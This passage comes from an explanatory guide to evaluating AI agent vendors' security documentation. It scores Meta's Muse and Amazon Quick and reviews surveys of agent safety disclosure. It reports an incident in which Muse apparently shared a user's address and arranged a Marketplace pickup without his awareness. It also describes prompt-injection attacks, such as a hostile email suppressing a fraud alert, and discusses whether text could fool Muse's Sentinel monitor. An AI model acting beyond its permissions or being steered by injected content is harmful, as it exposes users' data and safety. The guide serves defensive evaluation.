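The objection is strongest when criminals haven't noticed a danger and users can do nothing about it. Publishing then helps attackers before it helps anyone else. The vendor should first develop a way for users to protect themselves, as the mail assistant's vendor did with its drafts-only setting, and publish the entry the day it is ready.

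## Testing whether a published contract is good enough

A buyer, auditor or journalist has to judge a security contract using only what the vendor has published. Few vendors put everything in one document, so readers usually have to piece the contract together from help pages, dialogs, bounty rules and legal terms before deciding whether to rely on it.

### Eight questions

| Question | What counts as a pass |
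|---|---|
| 1. Which attackers should the product withstand, and with whose powers does it act? | A reader can tell whether the vendor promises protection from a stranger, a known contact and malware already on the user's machine, and what the agent can reach. |
| 2. Is every protection marked as enforced or model-level? | A reader can tell which limits would hold if the model did exactly what an attacker wanted. |
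| 3. Does each accepted risk name a harm and the setting that removes it? | The entry gives a concrete harm, the setting and its default. If no setting helps, the vendor admits it. |
| 4. How often do attacks succeed? | The vendor gives attempts, successes, scenarios, version and date for the product as sold, not only for the model inside it. |
| 5. Do the documentation, dialogs, bounty rules and legal terms agree? | No document promises more than another about the same protection. |
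| 6. Could a researcher predict which findings count? | Someone who has read only the rules can sort a few invented findings correctly. |
| 7. Who bears the loss? | The vendor answers separately for broken promises and accepted risks, and its terms match. |
| 8. Is the document current? | It has a date, the versions it covers and a dated list of changed promises. |

The fifth question takes the most work to answer. A practical method is to choose one protection, copy every sentence about it from all the documents into one place, and compare the strongest claim with the weakest. Anthropic's "Package managers only" label would have failed this test, because the setting also let Claude connect to Anthropic's own API.

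Evaluators should save a dated copy of each page, since vendors reword them. They should also write "not scored" instead of "fail" when the answer may be in a document they haven't checked. They shouldn't add up the scores, because a vendor that dates its pages carefully but describes a classifier as a guarantee has a bad contract even if its total is high.

### Scoring Muse and Amazon Quick

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can work in people's mail, calendars and other accounts, on 8 September 2026. Each user gets a separate virtual machine in the cloud. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, writes that Meta divided this machine into two security domains. Muse and the tools it runs work inside a container, and an administrator inside the container has no special rights outside it. The security services run outside the container, and Muse never sees the user's real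 credentials. Anything Muse does in the outside world must pass through a separate component called the Sentinel, which Muse cannot override.

Meta advised developers in its earlier "Agents Rule of Two" not to let an agent combine untrusted input, private data and the power to act externally unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. Muse combines all three, and the Sentinel is meant to be that check. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), the Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or asks the user. Users can also limit Muse's permissions to a particular task, service, transaction or period.

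Amazon Quick is a workplace assistant that can run automated workflows for a business. AWS's *AI and agent security in Amazon Quick* describes two ways to keep a person involved. A company can add a review step that pauses a workflow until somebody approves the action. This step is optional and has to be added to each workflow separately. In the preview of the desktop version, users can set each tool to Full Access, Read Only or Ask Each Time.

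The scores below are based on Meta's September launch documents and its reports on the Muse Spark models, and AWS's security guidance as of early December 2026. They don't cover either company's legal terms.

| Question | Muse | Amazon Quick |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attackers and powers | Partial: Meta plans for hostile content, but its description of the apps doesn't cover malware on the user's device | Partial: AWS is clear about what a workflow can reach; attackers not scored |
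| 2. Enforced or model-level | Partial: clear for the container and the classifiers, unclear for the Sentinel | Pass, for the approval controls |
| 3. Accepted risks and settings | Partial: a general admission of mistakes, and separate permission settings | Pass, for unattended workflows |
| 4. Success rate | Partial: Meta reports tests of a model | Not scored |
| 5. Agreement | Partial: the launch announcement sounds firmer than the technical post | Partial: the names of the permission levels match their descriptions; other documents not scored |
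| 6. Bounty rules | Pass | Not scored |
| 7. Who bears the loss | Not scored | Not scored |
| 8. Currency | Partial: dated, but Meta has since changed the product | Not scored |

Quick passes the third question because AWS gives an unusually specific warning. AWS explains that automated workflows use a service-level credential and are not limited by an individual user's permissions. A workflow can therefore reach anything that credential allows, whoever created it, and nobody is present to watch it run. An administrator can act on this warning by narrowing the credential or adding a review step.

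Meta similarly admits that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", though Sheasha expects the safety systems to make them less frequent and less damaging. The admission is honest, but users can't tell from it which permission to withhold to prevent a particular loss.

Meta conceded in its safety report on the earlier Muse Spark that the model was susceptible to prompt injection when it worked as an agent. Its evaluation report on Muse Spark 1.1 also includes tests of such attacks. These results are useful to developers, but a Muse user needs to know how often an attack gets past both the model and the Sentinel.

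The partial score for agreement comes from one sentence in the launch announcement, where Meta (2026) promised that "Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves". In the technical post, Sheasha discloses that Muse sends limited data out of the virtual machine for inference (running the model) and telemetry. Both statements can be true, for example if the Sentinel approves those transfers too, but someone who had read only the announcement would probably not expect routine transfers.

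Events after the launch affected other scores. On 21 September the researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app that let malware already running under the user's account steal the token that controls the agent. Columbus (2026) reports in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that Wardle used a compromised session to find the location of a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the flaw within a day. The quick fix suggests that Meta accepts some responsibility for attacks by local malware, which Google's policy excludes, but researchers can't tell from it how far that responsibility extends. Sheasha's list of Muse's apps, written two weeks before the disclosure, includes iOS, Android and the web but not the Mac.

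Later that week, another flaw became public that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. An outside researcher had reported it through the bug bounty, and Meta responded by adding a clearer warning inside Muse, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). In October, Meta introduced new models and described their safeguards, according to Pogorelec's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). The September post isn't misleading, because Sheasha had stated that it described the system at launch, but a reader has to combine several announcements to learn what protects Muse today.

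### Where careful readers could disagree

The Sentinel is the hardest item to score. It gets a partial score because Meta calls it an "agent", which suggests that a model makes at least some of its decisions, and text that fools Muse might fool the Sentinel too. It could instead be scored as an enforced control, because it runs outside the container and Muse has no way around it. A description of which decisions follow fixed rules would show which score is right.

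Muse's pass on the bounty rules test is also debatable. Meta pays up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user, so a researcher knows that injection is in scope and the effect on a victim matters. A strict reader would want to know whether a misleading summary counts as an effect and how often the attack has to work.

With Quick, the dispute would be over what counts as a "harm". AWS warns that an action can carry "broader risk" in an automated workflow, but doesn't give an example, such as a junior employee's workflow reading the payroll. A reader who requires a concrete harm would change the pass to a partial.

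Two people should therefore score the contract separately, each copying out the sentence that supports every score, before they compare results. If they still disagree after each has read the sentences the other copied, the wording is probably ambiguous, and the vendor's customers will disagree about it too.

### What surveys of agent documentation have found

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest detailed survey of agents' public documentation. From 95 candidates, the team selected 30 widely used, general-purpose agents: 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 business platforms. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents and, where possible, demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behaved. Seven specialists split the fields, so the same person judged a given field for every agent. At least one other annotator reviewed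 each entry, and the team resolved 37 discrepancies among the 1,350 entries by discussion. This low rate may overstate how clear the documents were if reviewers could see the first annotator's answer.

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 entries (about 8%). Vendors were therefore far more forthcoming about what their products do than about how safe they are. Business platforms had gaps in 66% of their safety entries, browser agents in 60% and chat products in 44%.

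Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and the researchers could document outside testing for only three. They found sandboxing or similar isolation documented for nine agents and defences against prompt injection for seven. Eighteen had a bug bounty or disclosure programme, a share close to what Piao, Li and Woods found among 264 vendors. Only four had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of the paper's case studies gives the number as two, but the findings name all four.) The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* adds that these four were among 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, so the other nine had no published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

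Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. But on 31 December 2025, the Index's cut-off date, Anthropic's security page still contained the overstated "strictly confined" claim about writing files. The Index records whether information exists, which is reasonable for a survey of 30 products, but a vendor can fill every field and still fail the second and fifth questions above.

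The survey also couldn't include documents that vendors share only with business customers. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm penetration-test its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results. Companies often show such reports to large customers under a confidentiality agreement, so the 66% figure may exaggerate how little those customers know. People using consumer agents rarely have a private report to ask for. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

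*Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of what vendors tell public-sector buyers about their AI products, cites interviews with people who write AI documentation. It reports that worries about competitors, legal exposure and reputation influenced what they disclosed voluntarily. A vendor that publishes no success rate may therefore never have run the test, or may have run it and disliked the result.

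The Index appears to have no 2026 edition yet, and other surveys from this year measure different things. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) covers the AI Risk Quadrant, which scored 100 agents on how many ways an attacker could reach them, how much damage they could do and how well they were defended. It found that 11% of the agents combine many points of attack with strong defences. The article's headline misreports this as only 11% being able to "survive a single hostile document". An agent with few points of attack would fall outside the 11% and might still be fairly safe.

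Russo and Choi (2026), in *Governing agentic AI*, examined reports that 31 organisations submitted under the Hiroshima AI Process, an international code of conduct for AI developers. Twenty-six of them build or deploy agents, and 20 of those described specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including its tools, data, memory and connections. These figures rely on what the organisations chose to report. A vendor that assesses the model alone will struggle to answer the first three questions, because the harm an agent can do depends on what it is connected to.

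### The reader test

The people who score contracts tend to know what a sandbox is, so a document could pass all eight questions and still mislead ordinary users. A vendor can check for this by giving the page to people who resemble its customers and didn't help write it. The vendor describes three situations and asks these readers what the agent could do to their data in each. They keep the page open so that their answers don't depend on memory.

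Here is a version for the mail assistant, with invented results from eight readers:

| Situation | Right answer | Readers who got it right |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks for last month's invoices. Could the assistant send them without asking you? | No, it has to wait until you confirm the address. | 7 of 8 |
| A thief has taken over the email account of your accountant, who is in your contacts. Could the assistant send the thief your old invoices? | Yes, while automatic replies are on. | 3 of 8 |
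| Your bank emails you a fraud alert. Could the morning summary leave it out? | Yes, a hostile message can cause this. | 6 of 8 |

The vendor should write down the correct answers before the test. At least one should be "no"; otherwise a reader who thinks the assistant can do anything would get full marks. A reader who guesses has a one in eight chance of getting all three yes-or-no questions right, so readers should also point to the sentence in the contract that supports each answer.

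Five of the eight readers misunderstood the second situation. If only 10% of owners misread that passage, a result this bad would occur about once in 2,300 tests, so the vendor can be confident that the problem is common without testing more people. The five may have thought the confirmation step covered every reply. The vendor should rewrite the passage and try it on eight new people, because the first eight may now know the answer.

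Even fewer readers are enough to reveal that a serious misunderstanding exists. The formula for repeated attacks also gives the chance that at least one randomly chosen reader misunderstands the passage:

| Share who misunderstand | Chance of finding it with 5 readers | With 10 readers | Readers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 29 |

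A small test is much worse at showing that a page is clear. If all eight readers answer correctly, the 95% confidence limit still allows that as many as 31% of owners could misunderstand the passage. A vendor with millions of customers should test more people before relying on a good result, especially where a mistake would have serious consequences.

Buyers can run the same test on their own staff. For Amazon Quick, they might ask them whether a workflow built by a colleague who can't open the payroll files could read those files anyway. Based on AWS's guidance, the correct answer is yes, if the service-level credential allows it.

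For Muse, a good question would be whether the agent could give a Marketplace buyer your home address without checking with you again. In September, Matt Robb reported on Threads that Muse had negotiated a Facebook Marketplace sale for him, shared his address and arranged a pickup without his realising that anyone was coming. According to *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026), Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used one Robb had already given. If a customer's staff can't find the answer in the vendor's documents, the customer should ask for it in writing before connecting anyone's account.
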